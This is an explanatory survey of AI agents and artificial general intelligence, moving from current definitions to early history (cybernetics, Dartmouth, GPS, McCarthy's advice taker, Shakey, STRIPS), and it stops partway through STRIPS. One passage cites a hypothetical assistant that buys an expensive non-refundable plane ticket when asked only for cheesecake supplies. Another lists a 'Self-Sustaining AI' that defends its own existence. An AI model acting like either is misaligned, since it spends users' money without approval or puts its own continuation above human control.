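# AI agents and the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, from the founders' aims to 2026

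## What an agent is, what general intelligence is, and why people connect them

In artificial intelligence (AI), an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to serve a goal. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual task. Many researchers hold that building agents is the way to AGI, and that the founders of the field in the 1940s and 1950s already meant to do this. The first claim is about engineering and the second is about history, so they need different evidence, but both depend on what people mean by "agent" and "general".

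### One trip, arranged two ways

Suppose a woman in Leeds wants four days in Lisbon in March for under £600. She types this into a chatbot, which is a language model (a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue a text plausibly) behind a chat window. It replies with a day-by-day plan and a list of airlines that fly the route. She does the rest herself. She looks up fares, finds that the cheap flight lands after midnight, asks the chatbot for alternatives, books, pays and puts the dates in her calendar. The chatbot has no access to the arrival time until she types it in.

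The same model becomes a language-model agent when software runs it in a loop with access to a web browser, her calendar and her payment card. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Her sentence about Lisbon now works as a goal. The agent searches for fares, reads that the cheap flight arrives after midnight, tries another airport, finds that taxes push the hotel over budget and picks a different hotel. The software around the model, which gives it tools, memory and instructions and carries out its actions, is called its harness.

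The agent's environment is whatever it observes and acts on, which here includes the airline sites, the calendar and the inbox. The agent plans when it works out beforehand that the flight dates have to be settled before the hotel. Autonomy is how much the system does without a person directing or approving each step, so an agent that waits for her approval before paying is less autonomous than one that pays without asking.

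Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts agents with ordinary software: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". Foster defines an agent as having a goal, a component that plans actions while the system runs, a memory that persists between interactions, and an interface to the environment. A language model alone does not meet this definition because it has no such memory and pursues no goal between interactions.

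Errors can accumulate when an agent carries out several steps on its own. Benthall and Clark (2025) calculate in *Validity Is What You Need* that a system that gets each step right 90% of the time gets four steps in a row right only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). This assumes that the system never corrects itself, and an agent that sees a booking fail and tries again will do better. A traveller using a chatbot can catch a mistake between steps, but an agent's mistake may go unnoticed until the end. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a hypothetical assistant that is told to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund.

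### A matter of degree

Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the field in *Defining AI Agents* and found that researchers have no standard definition of "agent". Even the leading companies emphasize different things. OpenAI emphasizes sparing the user work, describing agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic emphasizes who directs the work, defining agents as language models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage".

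Older definitions are much wider. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook counts anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors as an agent, which includes a thermostat. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) set this definition beside six later ones in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. A chatbot is arguably an agent too. Benthall and Clark observe that companies adjust chatbots to win more approval from users, which already makes them agents in the classic sense of systems that maximise something. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, say that ChatGPT alone is not agentic, and reserve the word for something like a system that carries out a whole literature review from a single request. These authors agree about what ChatGPT does but define agents differently.

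Shavit and colleagues described "agenticness", which systems have to varying degrees, instead of drawing a line between agents and other systems. They split it into four parts. Goal complexity is how hard the goal would be for a person and how wide a range of goals the system can reach. Environmental complexity is how many fields, people and tools are involved and how long the task lasts, so a program that plays any board game expertly ranks above one that plays only chess. Adaptability is how well the system copes with the unexpected, which a human customer-service worker does better than a rule-based phone menu. The fourth part is independence from supervision, and their example is a car that can drive itself under certain conditions.

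They attached no units to any of these, so the placements below are rough comparisons.

| System | Complexity of the goal | Complexity of the environment | Adaptability | Independence from supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Very low: hold one temperature | Very low: one reading, one switch | Almost none: heats on with the window open | Very high: runs for years unattended |
| Chess program | Hard, but always the same: win the game | Low: 64 squares and fixed rules | High for new positions, none for new rules | High within a game |
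| Chatbot | Wide: questions on almost any subject | Low: the conversation | High for odd questions; it meets no other surprises | Low: waits for a person at every turn |
| Coding agent | High: build or repair part of a large program | High: files, tests, tools, other people's code | Fairly high: reads an error and tries another fix | Fairly high: long stretches of work between checks |

The thermostat is much more independent than the chatbot, but that doesn't make it the better agent, because it is easy to run unattended when the job is to compare two numbers. Independence matters in combination with the other parts, when the goal is complicated and the surroundings can change unexpectedly. Only the coding agent does fairly well in every column, and even its independence is limited. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that such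 systems typically start work only when a user triggers a task.

"Autonomy" has a second meaning. Russell and Norvig, quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on what it perceives and learns. By that test a thermostat has practically no autonomy, however long it runs alone, because its designer decided in advance everything it will ever do. Foster's definition excludes it on similar grounds, ruling out software that merely applies a fixed correction whenever a system drifts from a set state, as a thermostat does. Here "autonomy" means independence from a supervisor, as in the Lisbon example.

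### What "general" means

Definitions of AGI differ on whether it has to be an agent. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) credits Mark Gubrud with first using the term in 1997. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can be used in nearly any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. A 2007 book edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin added requirements, including "autonomous self-control" and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was built. OpenAI's Charter also includes autonomy in its definition.

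Other definitions of AGI do not require a system to act without supervision. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the psychology of human intelligence, including reasoning, long-term memory and visual processing, and gives each a tenth of the total score. Planning counts as one kind of reasoning, but acting on a plan without supervision is not scored, so a system could in principle score 100% while doing nothing until someone asked it a question. The paper gives separate names to an AI that can keep itself running and defend its existence ("Self-Sustaining AI"), one that can do all of AI research without people ("Recursive AI") and one that makes human labour obsolete ("Replacement AI"), and says that some such systems may arrive before AGI or after it.

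Whether a real system counts as AGI depends on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test one claim against five families of definition. The claim is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It held only under the family based on task performance. It could not be judged under the economic family, which requires evidence that AI is replacing labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exercise is more an illustration than a finding, but it does explain how people can disagree about the same system, as they did over the claims of September 2026 that AGI had arrived.

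*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to using humans as the standard for general intelligence. It argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and that speed of adaptation to new tasks would be a clearer measure. The point is reasonable, but most of the debate about agents and AGI takes human range as the target, so any account of that debate must do the same.

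### Autonomous and narrow, broad and passive

Agency and generality don't always rise together, so connecting them takes an argument. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated four systems for autonomy and generality, each on a scale from 0 to 5. A Waymo self-driving car got 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality because it can carry passengers through city traffic without a driver but can do nothing else. ChatGPT-3.5 got 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, got 3 for autonomy and 1 for generality.

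In their remaining case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with tools such as control of a web browser, scored one point higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy and the same on generality. Tools and better reasoning had let the system do more by itself, but the range of things it could do, as measured on this scale, had not widened. These scores are two authors' judgements on a coarse scale, about models that are now old, so a one-point difference is weak evidence. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a more independent system must be more general.

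Shavit and colleagues likewise call agenticness conceptually distinct from generality, but their measure of agenticness includes goal complexity, which covers how wide a range of goals a system can reach. That range is close to what most people mean by generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make generality itself one of the four properties that constitute agency. Anyone who measures agency in either way will find that more general systems are more agentic, partly because the measure guarantees it.

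The link between agency and general intelligence could also hold even though a car and a chatbot each have one without the other. Passive systems might get a good part of the way to human range and then stall. There are four arguments for expecting this, or for expecting agents to get further.

### Four arguments for the link

The argument from definition is that general intelligence is the ability to reach many kinds of goals, so a general AI is an able agent. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave this idea a mathematical form in 2007. No experiment can refute a definition, but evidence can show that it classifies systems badly. One piece of evidence against this definition would be a system that answered questions in every field as well as the experts and never pursued a goal, but that people still called generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues think language models already fit this description,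 and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which spoke only when asked. Will Conner, a reader, replied in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively is plausibly part of what "general" means. Conner's view would be stronger if passive systems kept failing at intellectual tasks because they could not pursue a goal.

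According to the argument from experience, general ability can only be learned by acting and seeing the results. Lassiter and Bent trace a version of it to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who held in 1986 that intelligent behaviour develops out of an agent's interaction with its environment. Its modern form relies on reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error that makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward. The argument is stronger if systems that learn only from recorded text stop improving and practice in acting then improves them even on tasks they never practised, and weaker if text alone turns out to be enough. But a system might learn by acting and then, once trained, only answer questions, so the argument supports agents as a way of making AGI and gives much less reason to think the finished system must be an agent.

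People who build agents from language models tend to argue that the models already have broad knowledge and lack only planning, memory and tools, which agents supply. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in 2025, it scored 57% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories, which is the sort of profile this argument predicts. Researchers can test the argument by adding the missing parts to an unchanged model and checking whether it improves across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. If it improves on only a few kinds of task, or keeps making the same mistakes, something else is missing. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that add-ons solve the problem, because they think long inputs and search tools hide the lack of a real memory without supplying one. Burnell and colleagues favour testing a system together with its tools, but admit that the intelligence people credit to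 a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

The argument from work is that AI is general when it can do most human work, including AI research, and that work requires acting. AI research matters especially because a system that could do all of it could build more capable successors. Evidence that agents can complete many kinds of paid job without anyone repairing the results would support the argument, as would evidence that employers get far less from AI that only advises. But economic value alone is a poor sign of generality. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the iPhone earns billions and is not generally intelligent. Benthall and Clark argue that once a business has worked out exactly what it wants and how to check it, smaller specialised models can often replace the general one inside the agent. Many quite narrow agents could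 then do a great deal of the work between them, and the argument would have to show that a single system could do most of it.

### What the founders wanted

None of these arguments depends on what anyone intended in the 1950s. The 1955 proposal that gave the field its name, quoted in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025), conjectured that people could describe any feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. That is plainly an ambition to build something general. To find out whether the founders also had in mind a machine that acts on its own, we have to look at their papers and the programs they built.

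What the founders wanted cannot settle whether agents lead to AGI. They may have wanted agents and been wrong about where agents would lead, or they may have cared mainly about reasoning and left the more promising approach to others. The evidence has to come from what systems can do, and most of it is recent.

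## Goal-seeking machines and the founding of AI, 1943 to 1959

Engineers had built machines that pursued simple goals before anyone spoke of artificial intelligence. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to define what it means to pursue a goal. The essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which was to forecast from tracking data where an enemy plane would be when a shell arrived (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*). The essay became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines.

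Scientists of the time distrusted the word "purpose" because it seemed to require a cause that came after its effect, as if hitting the ship made the torpedo turn. The three men explained purpose by a present signal instead of a future event. In their account, a machine has a purpose when the gap between its current state and some final state controls what it does. A target-seeking torpedo that has drifted to the left picks up a signal from the ship and steers right, correcting less as the error shrinks. Engineers call this negative feedback. A clock runs in an orderly way but has no purpose of its own because it doesn't work toward a final condition. A gun has no purpose of its own either, even if its owner has one.

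They supported the idea with a comparison from medicine. A machine that steers towards a moving light may correct too hard and swing past it, then receive a stronger signal from the other side and swing back further, until it misses altogether. Patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull, do something very similar when they lift a glass of water to drink. The hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum controls this kind of feedback, so their account of purpose included a hypothesis about the brain as well as a definition.

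They also graded purposeful behaviour by how much prediction it requires. An amoeba just follows whatever attracts it. A cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, and a person who throws a stone at a moving target has to foresee two paths, the target's and the stone's. They thought people might differ from other mammals partly in how many such predictions they can combine.

Forecasting a path falls short of planning, which means comparing what different actions would lead to before taking any of them. Suppose a breakwater lies between the torpedo and the ship. Going around it means turning away from the ship for a while, which increases the error, so a torpedo that only reduces its error will hit the breakwater. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also did not explain how anything chooses between goals. It said that when we decide to drink, we select a purpose and the muscles follow, but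 it did not address why someone picks up the glass instead of finishing a letter. A thermostat meets its definition of purpose. The paper described the simplest kind of agent, with one goal set by somebody else, and did not claim that such machines would become generally intelligent.

### The Dartmouth proposal

In 1955 four men asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to bring ten researchers together for two months in the summer of 1956. They were the Dartmouth College mathematician John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve kinds of problems that only people could then solve (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*).

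They listed seven topics: how to program computers to use their full capacity, how to get a computer to use language, how to arrange artificial neurons to form concepts, how to measure the amount of calculation a problem needs, self-improvement, abstraction, and the role of randomness in creative thought. Acting in the world is not among them. Abstraction comes closest, because they wanted machines to form abstractions "from sensory and other data", but a machine could do that without moving anything.

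The goal-seeking machines appear later in McCarthy and colleagues' proposal, in each man's statement about his own research. *AI Magazine* omitted these statements to save space when it reprinted the proposal in 2006, so people who know only the reprint have not seen the best evidence for the claim that the founders set out to build agents.

Most of that evidence is in Minsky's statement. He began with a machine that has inputs, outputs and some way of varying its responses. A trainer tells it when it has succeeded or failed, and by trial and error it comes to show "goal-seeking" behaviour. Minsky thought such a machine was easy to design, and today we would call this reinforcement learning. But the machine would learn very slowly in complicated surroundings unless it could group the things it sensed, so that a door seen from the left and from the right counted as one door. It would also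 have to group its own movements by the changes they produce, so that many different sequences of motor commands counted as opening the door.

Minsky then proposed pairing the two kinds of grouping. From each pair, the machine could predict what it would sense after a given act, and with enough pairs it would have "an abstract model of the environment". It would look for solutions to a problem inside the model before trying them outside, which Minsky said would make its behaviour look rather "imaginative". This is a world model, a system's internal means of predicting the results of its actions, and it supplies the planning that Rosenblueth and colleagues had left out. A torpedo with such a model could find the way round the breakwater before setting off. In 1955 Minsky had only a tentative scheme for such a machine, set out in his dissertation, and he hoped to be nearly ready to program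 it by the following summer.

Shannon offered two topics. One was how to compute reliably with unreliable parts. The other was to design a series of environments, each with a model brain that could adapt to it. Discussions of mechanical intelligence usually focused on the most advanced human activities, such as proving theorems, writing music or playing chess. Shannon wanted to start with simple environments that were indifferent to the machine and work up to those activities in easy stages, because even the human brain adapts to the simpler features of its environment first. This is close to the argument from experience, but Shannon's environments were to be mathematical structures, and he emphasized describing them clearly.

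Rochester's subject was originality. He borrowed the psychologist Kenneth Craik's idea that the brain builds "little engines" that simulate the environment. A person forms a goal and thinks of an action, the engine predicts where the action would lead, and the person goes ahead if the prediction matches the goal. This account includes a goal, a world model and an action, but Rochester used it to explain how people solve problems they already understand. He wanted to build a machine that would use controlled randomness to find an unexpected answer when the engine's predictions were wrong.

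McCarthy was the most doubtful about learning by acting. He wrote that applying trial and error directly to the link between the senses and movement would not lead to very complicated behaviour. He thought it had to work at a higher level, where people use language to form and test conjectures. So he planned to devise an artificial language in which a computer could make conjectures and refer to its own progress. He hoped that a machine using it would learn "to play games well and do other tasks".

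The proposal therefore strongly supports only the part of the claim about the founders that concerns generality. Only Minsky described a machine that senses, plans and acts to reach a goal, and none of them said that general intelligence required one. A mailing list sent after the summer defined the problem of artificial intelligence as making a machine behave in ways that would be called intelligent in a human. Giving a good answer and taking a good action both count as behaving, so the definition does not settle whether an intelligent machine must act to reach goals.

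Perhaps the early researchers wanted machines that act but lacked the equipment. Rodney Brooks, in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*, traces this explanation to Alan Turing, who considered in 1948 how to build a machine that fully imitated a person. Turing reasoned that the sensors and motors of the day might not be good enough, and that it would be best to start with games, codes, translation and mathematics. Brooks thinks the early researchers chose subjects that needed little sensing or action for the same reason, and that general human intelligence remained their goal throughout. There is a good deal of truth in this explanation. In the early 1960s, a researcher who wanted to get a picture into a computer had to print a photograph, wrap it round a drum and scan it with a single light sensor. But equipment doesn't explain McCarthy's position, because he objected to a way of learning,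 and that objection would have applied even to a perfect robot.

The meeting produced no dramatic advances. According to Mitchell, in *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, it marked the new field off from related efforts and settled which problems the field would work on. Those problems drew more on programs that worked on symbols than on Minsky's sensing and moving machine.

### Means and ends

In March 1956, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon added four pages to the Dartmouth papers, proposing work on chess, mathematical proof and theories of how machines might learn and solve problems. Around that time, they and the programmer J. C. Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. Its successor was the General Problem Solver, or GPS. The typescript of *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) is dated 30 December 1958, and the magazine *Computers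 and Automation* (1959) printed the paper that the three men gave in Paris the following June.

GPS was partly a theory of psychology. The researchers had asked college students to solve logic problems while thinking aloud, and they wrote the program to follow the same steps. They called its main method means-ends analysis, and it works like this:

1. Compare what you have with what you want, and pick out the most important difference.
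2. Find an operator that affects that kind of difference. An operator is anything that turns one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards.
3. If the operator can be applied to what you have, apply it. If not, treat whatever stands in the way as a new problem and go back to step 1 with that.
4. Compare the result with what you want, and carry on until nothing differs.

Newell, Shaw and Simon introduced the method with the example of a parent who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is one of distance, and a car changes distance. But his car needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the people there don't know he needs one, so he needs a telephone to tell them. Each step from the school to the telephone follows sensibly from the one before. Once the shop has the message, he can work back from the battery to the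 car to the school.

This method could continue forever without reaching its goal, so the program had two safeguards. It ranked differences by difficulty and dealt with the hardest first, even if that created easier ones. It also dropped any new subgoal that was no easier than the goal it served.

The problems that GPS solved in the paper were of another sort, drawn from logic and trigonometry. In one, it had to turn the formula R·(−P ⊃ Q) into (Q ∨ P)·R. If R stands for "it is Monday", P for "the train is running" and Q for "the bus is running", GPS starts from "It is Monday, and if the train isn't running, the bus is" and has to reach "The bus or the train is running, and it is Monday". GPS compares the two and finds "it is Monday" at the wrong end, so it applies a rule that swaps the two halves. Next it finds an "if" where it needs an "or". The first rule it tries doesn't work on a sentence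 containing "if", and removing the "if" is the problem it is already trying to solve, so GPS drops that rule. Another rule changes "if the train isn't running, the bus is" into "the train or the bus is running". Only the order of train and bus is still wrong, and a second swap corrects it. The whole solution took 16 goals and subgoals, and a proof that (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x equals 1 took 33.

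Means-ends analysis looks only one step ahead, so GPS also has a planning method. GPS removes some of the detail from a problem, for example by ignoring the order of the symbols and the difference between "and" and "or". It solves the simpler version, then uses that solution as an outline for the full one. This can greatly shorten the search. If every step offers five choices, a nine-step solution is one of 5⁹, or about two million, sequences. If the outline divides the solution into three stretches of three steps, each stretch has 5³ = 125 possible sequences, which makes 375 in all. The outline can be wrong. In the paper's example, the first plan failed when GPS filled in the details, and the second worked.

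So GPS had goals and could plan, which is more than a homing torpedo could do. But it worked only on problems where nothing unexpected could happen. Swapping the halves of a formula always succeeds, and nothing else changes in the meantime. The parent may find that nobody at the shop answers the phone, or that the school has closed by the time the new battery arrives, and he will have to notice and think again. GPS never had to do this, because its programmers gave it a complete description at the start. Its mistakes also wasted only computer time, since it could always return to an earlier formula. The nursery-school trip was just an illustration of the reasoning, and GPS's designers expressed only "some hope" that it might manage everyday common-sense thinking.

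They called GPS general in the limited sense that its methods were separate from its subject matter, so the same methods served for both logic and trigonometry. A person still had to tell it what the objects, operators and differences were for each new subject. They expected that GPS would eventually need to discover special methods for each subject, such as turning everything into sines and cosines in trigonometry, but it could not yet do so. Newell worked on making such programs more general for the rest of his life. The National Academy of Sciences memoir *Allen Newell* (2024) describes his increasing focus on the "limitations and inflexibilities" that kept these early programs from becoming a wholly general theory of the mind.

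Minsky's survey of the field, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 1961, supports this. He observed that most of the experimental work concerned well-defined problems, which have a systematic way to check a proposed answer. He wrote that machines would have to build models of their environments to handle broad classes of problems. In 1955 he had wanted such a model so that a machine could act cleverly, but by 1961 he considered it a condition for generality. That comes closer to a reason for linking agents with general intelligence than anything in the Dartmouth proposal.

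### The advice taker

McCarthy also wanted programs that could deal with everyday life, and he thought stating ordinary facts in logic was the way to build them. He presented the idea in late 1958 at a conference in Teddington, near London. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1960) called the proposed program the advice taker. He said the ultimate aim was programs that learn from experience as well as people do, but he thought a program had to be capable of being told something before it could learn it. Programmers mostly give computers lists of orders, whereas people mostly give each other facts and a few requests, and leave the listener to work out what to do. The listener can use a fact such as "the airport is in this county" for many goals that the speaker never thought of.

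His example was a man who is sitting at his desk at home and wants to get to the airport. These are the main premises about the trip:

| In McCarthy's notation | In English |
|---|---|
| at(I, desk) | I am at my desk |
| at(desk, home), at(car, home) | The desk and the car are at home |
| at(home, county), at(airport, county) | My home and the airport are both in the county |
| walkable(home), drivable(county) | One can walk about the home and drive about the county |
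| did(go(x, y, z)) → at(I, y) | If I have gone from x to y by means z, I am at y |
| want(at(I, airport)) | I want to be at the airport |

Another premise makes "at" transitive, so that whatever is at the desk is also at home. Two rules cover travel. I can walk from one place to another if I am at the first and both lie within somewhere walkable. To drive, I need the places to lie within somewhere drivable, the car to be at the starting point and myself to be in the car. From all this the advice taker was to reason roughly as follows:

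1. I am at the desk, so I can walk to the car.
2. If I were at the car, I could drive from home to the airport.
3. Having walked to the car, I would be at the car. Having driven to the airport, I would be at the airport.
4. Walking therefore gets me from the desk to the car, and driving gets me from the car to the airport.
5. Walking and then driving gets me from the desk to the airport.
6. do(go(desk, car, walking)).

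The sixth line is an instruction. It depends on the premise that if a series of actions leads from the present situation to a result the program wants, the program should do the first action. "The deduction of the last proposition initiates action," McCarthy wrote. After carrying out the instruction, the program would go back to deducing. He also included a rule that makes the program check where it is now when it wants to be somewhere.

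In outline, the advice taker resembles a modern agent. It has a goal, knowledge of its surroundings and a plan, and it repeatedly chooses an action and carries it out, much as a language-model agent does. But the actions McCarthy listed were printing sentences, moving sentences from one list to another and restarting the deduction, none of which could carry out a physical step such as walking to a car. The advice taker was also only a proposal. McCarthy planned to write another paper on how it would select its premises before he and Minsky, his partner in the design, started programming it.

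### Bar-Hillel's objections

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel told the conference that the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". The printed discussion records four main objections, which Lifschitz, McCain and colleagues revisited some forty years later in *Getting to the Airport*.

Bar-Hillel started with the word "at". If it means being close to something, it isn't transitive, because each thing in a chain can be close to the next while the first and last are a continent apart. McCarthy replied that he had meant it only for the relation between a place and a smaller place inside it. Lifschitz and colleagues sided with Bar-Hillel, since a man at his desk is not inside the desk, but they found the notation easy to repair.

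Bar-Hillel's next objection was harder to answer. He asked how "walk to your car" could follow from those premises by sound deduction, when it might be cheaper to call a taxi or wiser to cancel the flight. Lifschitz and colleagues agree that a plan doesn't follow from a problem in that way. Similarly, you can't deduce from x² = 9 that x is 3, because −3 is also a solution. Given McCarthy's premise about wanting and a few facts about taxis, the program will deduce both that the man should walk to his car and that he should phone for a taxi. If he also wants to stay at home with a sick child, it will deduce that he should leave and that he should stay. The premise doesn't account for the cost of a plan, and it provides no way to choose between conflicting goals, which was also missing from the work of Rosenblueth and colleagues fifteen years earlier.

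Bar-Hillel also complained that the example ignored time. Whether the plan is any good depends on when the flight leaves, how far away the airport is and how fast the car goes, and he argued that including all that would make the argument many orders of magnitude more complicated. McCarthy agreed that practical problems needed a more complicated model. He said he had chosen the example as a way to think about the reasoning, and he believed that the conceptual difficulties already arose at this simple level, so solving them there would make it easy to add the rest.

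McCarthy was right about where the difficulties would arise, but too optimistic about how quickly researchers would solve them. Even the two-step trip contains what researchers later named the frame problem. After the man has walked to the car, the program can't infer that the car is still at home, because none of the premises states that things stay put unless something moves them. Researchers eventually found ways to express that assumption in logic, but Lifschitz and colleagues write that the tools for stating the whole airport problem properly had become available only a few years before their paper.

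Bar-Hillel called his remaining objection the major one. A machine with millions of facts in memory has to pick out the few that matter for a given problem, and he did not believe any program could do this for every problem. McCarthy had sketched an answer in the paper. The program would start with the goal and look for anything filed under wanting to be at the airport, then under wanting to be somewhere, then under wanting anything at all, collecting the rules it found. In his reply, McCarthy instead defended his choice of general premises over ready-made ones such as "I can drive from home to the airport". With n known places there would be n(n − 1)/2 such facts, or 4,950 for a hundred places, and he thought it would be cheating to let the machine start with them all. That is a fair point about what to store, but it does not explain how the program would find what it needed.

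Oliver Selfridge, a computer scientist in the audience, thought that Bar-Hillel was applying the wrong test. In his view, the test was whether McCarthy could make small changes to the program until it worked, and nobody knew that yet. Lifschitz and colleagues eventually got a computer to produce the plan of walking to the car and driving to the airport, but they had to choose the relevant facts for it themselves. They admitted that researchers could say about as little as in 1959 about how a machine might choose those facts.

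## Planners and robots that acted on goals, 1960 to 1980

The advice taker was only a proposal, and GPS worked on formulas that changed only when it changed them. Between 1966 and 1972, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California developed Shakey, the first mobile robot that could plan its actions and carry them out.

### A robot for reconnaissance

SRI asked the Pentagon's research office for money in April 1964. Nilsson (1964), in *Research in Intelligent Automata (Phase I)*, proposed to build machines for tasks that normally need more or less continuous human control, and he sorted such tasks into three groups. Machines could already do the first, such as flying a drone on a set course. He targeted the second, which included directing a city's traffic, playing championship chess and driving patrol vehicles that gather information in hostile territory. The third, which included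 managing a company and devising physical theories, called for creativity and intuition. Nilsson assumed, without giving an argument, that work on the second group would probably lay the foundation for the third, though he allowed that the third might need entirely new principles. His assumption is an early version of the claim that agents lead to general intelligence.

Nilsson's design had two levels. A person would supply the main goal, a "cognitor" would break it into subgoals, and an "actor" would turn each subgoal into movements. A vehicle that had to cross a stream, for example, would first need to find a place to ford it. He saw no point in making a machine learn subgoals that its designer already knew would be useful. The hard research problem was to get it to find subgoals the designer had not foreseen.

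A later proposal, *Application of Intelligent Automata to Reconnaissance* (December 1965), narrowed the purpose to reconnaissance. Its long-range goal was to develop machines that would gather and transmit information in hostile surroundings between 1970 and 1980. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency began to support the work in 1966, according to DARPA's *Shakey the Robot*, and The Robot Report puts its funding at $750,000. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Shakey*, recall that a general who came to see the robot asked whether it could carry a 36-inch blade. They also recall that Charles Rosen, who inspired the project, had another motive. He wanted to combine all the parts of AI, from vision and planning to learning and language, in one system for the first time.

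### What Shakey could sense and do

Shakey was a cart about the size of a small refrigerator, with a television camera that shook when the cart moved. It had no arm, so it could only push things. Rosen (1970), in *An Experimental Mobile Automaton*, gives the camera's resolution as 240 lines and 16 shades of grey. An optical range-finder measured distances between 3 and 30 feet to within about 10 percent, and wire whiskers detected collisions. The robot estimated its position by counting the steps of its wheel motors. A computer elsewhere in the building controlled the cart by radio.

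SRI simplified the robot's surroundings to suit these sensors. They contained boxes and wedges with flat sides, which the team painted red, grey or white. The team had tried black for contrast but switched to red because the range-finder needed some reflected light. They chose floor tiles without visible markings, fitted dark baseboards so that the camera could see where the walls began, and used overhead lighting that left almost no shadows. The team judged its first step towards general vision "very small indeed", in a report reprinted in *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), a collection of the project's reports.

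Rosen described three tasks for the first version of Shakey, which the team completed in 1969. In the easiest, an experimenter typed a destination, and the robot, starting without a map, took a picture and planned a route around the obstacles it could see. If it hit something it had missed, it stopped, backed up, took another picture and replanned the rest of the route. After several trips it had a reasonable map. In the second task it had to push several objects together, and in the third it had to push a box off a low platform that its wheels could not climb. The team had given it some general facts about ramps, from which it worked out that it should find the ramp, push it against the platform, roll up and push the box off.

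The planning was impressive, but the robot often failed to carry out the plan. Its wheels slipped, or an object was not quite where the computer had recorded it, and in the second and third tasks nothing checked whether one step had worked before the next began. Raphael (1972) wrote in *Robot Research at Stanford Research Institute* that a long plan therefore had virtually no chance of success, even if the plan was right.

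In *Meet Shaky, the First Electronic Person*, published by *Life* magazine in November 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach described the robot noticing that only one corner of the ramp touched the platform and nudging the ramp until the gap closed. But a few months earlier, Rosen had reported that Shakey lacked this kind of checking. Darrach also quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Other researchers told Darrach that they would need fifteen, but nothing Shakey did in 1970 justified either estimate.

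### What an action leaves unchanged

The first version of Shakey planned by proving theorems, which raised a difficulty already present in McCarthy's example of a trip to the airport. A logical axiom is always true, but "the robot is at A" becomes false as soon as the robot moves. So the program labeled each changeable fact with the situation in which it held, and treated every action as producing a new situation. To find a plan, it proved that some situation existed in which the goal was true. The proof contained the actions that led to that situation.

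In Raphael's example, a robot at A must shut an open window at B. The plan is to go to B and shut the window. The program is given the fact that the window is open in the first situation, but moving to B creates a second situation, and no axiom states that the window is still open in it. Somebody has to add a rule that an open window stays open when the robot moves.

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem, the need to state what each action leaves unchanged. While working out in logic how one person could telephone another, they had to assume that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With *m* kinds of changeable fact and *n* kinds of action, a programmer may have to write *m* × *n* such rules. Twenty kinds of fact and ten kinds of action could need 200 rules,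 nearly all stating that an action does not change a fact. The program has to search through these rules whenever it makes a plan.

People hardly notice the problem because they assume that most things stay as they are. But this assumption is hard to state exactly. It has to let the program conclude that the window is still open, and withdraw that conclusion if it learns that the wind has blown the window shut.

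### How STRIPS planned

Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson worked around the frame problem with a planner called STRIPS (the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), which was part of the second version of Shakey, completed in 1971. Fikes and Nilsson (1993) write in *STRIPS, a retrospective* that they were frustrated with the logical difficulties and wanted a planner that worked. They still used logic to describe each state of the world, but they assumed that an action changes only what its description lists.

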